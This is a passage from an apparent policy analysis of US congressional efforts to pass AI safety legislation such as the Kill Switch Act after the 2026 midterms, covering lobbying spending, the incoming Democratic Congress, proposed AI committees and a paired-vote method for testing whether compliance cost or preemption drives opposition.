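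The effect of this spending is hard to determine. Political groups prefer to support candidates who are likely to win, so a high success rate is weak evidence of influence. A better measure would compare how members voted on AI before and after a group spent money in their districts, but Congress has held almost no votes on AI. A group could also influence a member without spending its money, if the member drops a safety bill for fear of hostile advertising.

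Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, believes the technology industry's influence on Congress is decisive. He says that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, and that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". His account doesn't fit the past few months very well, because OpenAI supported the Senate talks and Anthropic was circulating its own bill, but neither effort led to a law.

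He has a better case about what a bill will contain. The donors on both sides include developers that the law would regulate, and Anthropic's draft showed that a company on the "safety" side may still want a milder law than the advocates it supports do. The election also drew more attention to AI. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers were prominent in important races. This is weak evidence of a mandate for any particular safety bill, because voters who dislike a nearby data center don't necessarily have an opinion on shutdown capability. Transformer, in its series on the 2028 election, expects AI spending in that race to far exceed the midterm total.

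### The new Congress in January

Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce all the current ones. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are already discussing how to establish guardrails quickly.

The largest change is that opponents will no longer control the House schedule. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18, making him the fourth-ranking member of the leadership that will set the agenda. In that position, he can press the other leaders directly for a vote on the Kill Switch Act. He would still prefer to pass the bill before January, and told Bloomberg Government that it "can be done in a lame duck session".

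Republicans have a reason to consider that offer, because a narrow bill in December might take some pressure off Congress and spare developers a stronger bill in the spring. Democrats have a reason to wait for the stronger bill, but a bill they write alone will be subject to the same Senate rule. If they hold 51 seats, for example, they would need nine Republicans to reach 60 votes, and 16 to override a veto.

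Trump might not veto every safety bill. In September he called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. But his administration has held back releases and ordered developers to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A bill that gives these practices a legal basis would burden companies less than his words suggest, though it would also limit what his officials can do without giving reasons.

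Moran is starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Newsweek describes it as the first caucus specifically for the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Moran sponsors the Kill Switch Act and Beyer sponsors the SAFE AI Act, two of the competing bills. A caucus can help members agree on one text and recruit others, but it can't hold a binding vote or send a bill to the floor.

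A committee could do more if it had the power to send bills to the floor. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee in the House, according to Solender. Slotkin wants a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee could send bills to both floors, an unusual power for a joint committee. An AI committee with the same power could settle the dispute about departments before a bill reached the leadership. A committee that could only hold hearings would add another set of recommendations to those of the 24-member House task force that Obernolte and Lieu led in the last Congress.

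### A vote that would test the cost objection

Members give several reasons for opposing these bills, and a single vote on a whole bill doesn't show which reasons mattered. Comparing votes on two versions that differ in just one respect could show whether that difference changed members' votes.

The July FRONTIER Act is the best starting point because it already gives Republicans preemption. Suppose most House Republicans voted against that version, and then enough of the same members changed their votes to pass a second version with the same preemption clause but cheaper duties, perhaps without the outside reviews. Since preemption could not explain the change, that would be strong evidence that cost was the obstacle.

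The reverse test would keep the duties and change the clause on state laws. The table shows how to read the results.

| Change to the bill | Opponents switch to yes | Opponents still vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper duties, same preemption | Cost was the obstacle | Cost was not enough to explain their votes |
| Stronger preemption, same duties | Preemption was the obstacle | Preemption was not enough to explain their votes |

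If the same members opposed every version, their reason would probably be something other than cost, such as distrust of giving the government a shutdown power or loyalty to a president who opposes regulation. Rand Paul's objection to Kennedy's bill seems to be of this kind.

The cheaper version of the bill should guarantee that no review could delay a release, while keeping the reporting and shutdown duties. Removing some paperwork would not satisfy Johnson, who is worried about losing an advantage to China, and a month's delay costs a large developer far more than a year of paperwork. If Johnson's allies still opposed the amended bill, compliance cost would be a poor explanation for their position.

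Recorded votes on final passage are better evidence of support for a bill than votes on amendments alone, because a member who votes yes on final passage has to accept the bill in its final form. An opponent can vote for an amendment that weakens a bill and then vote against the weakened version. Members also sometimes support an amendment because they expect it to make the bill fail.
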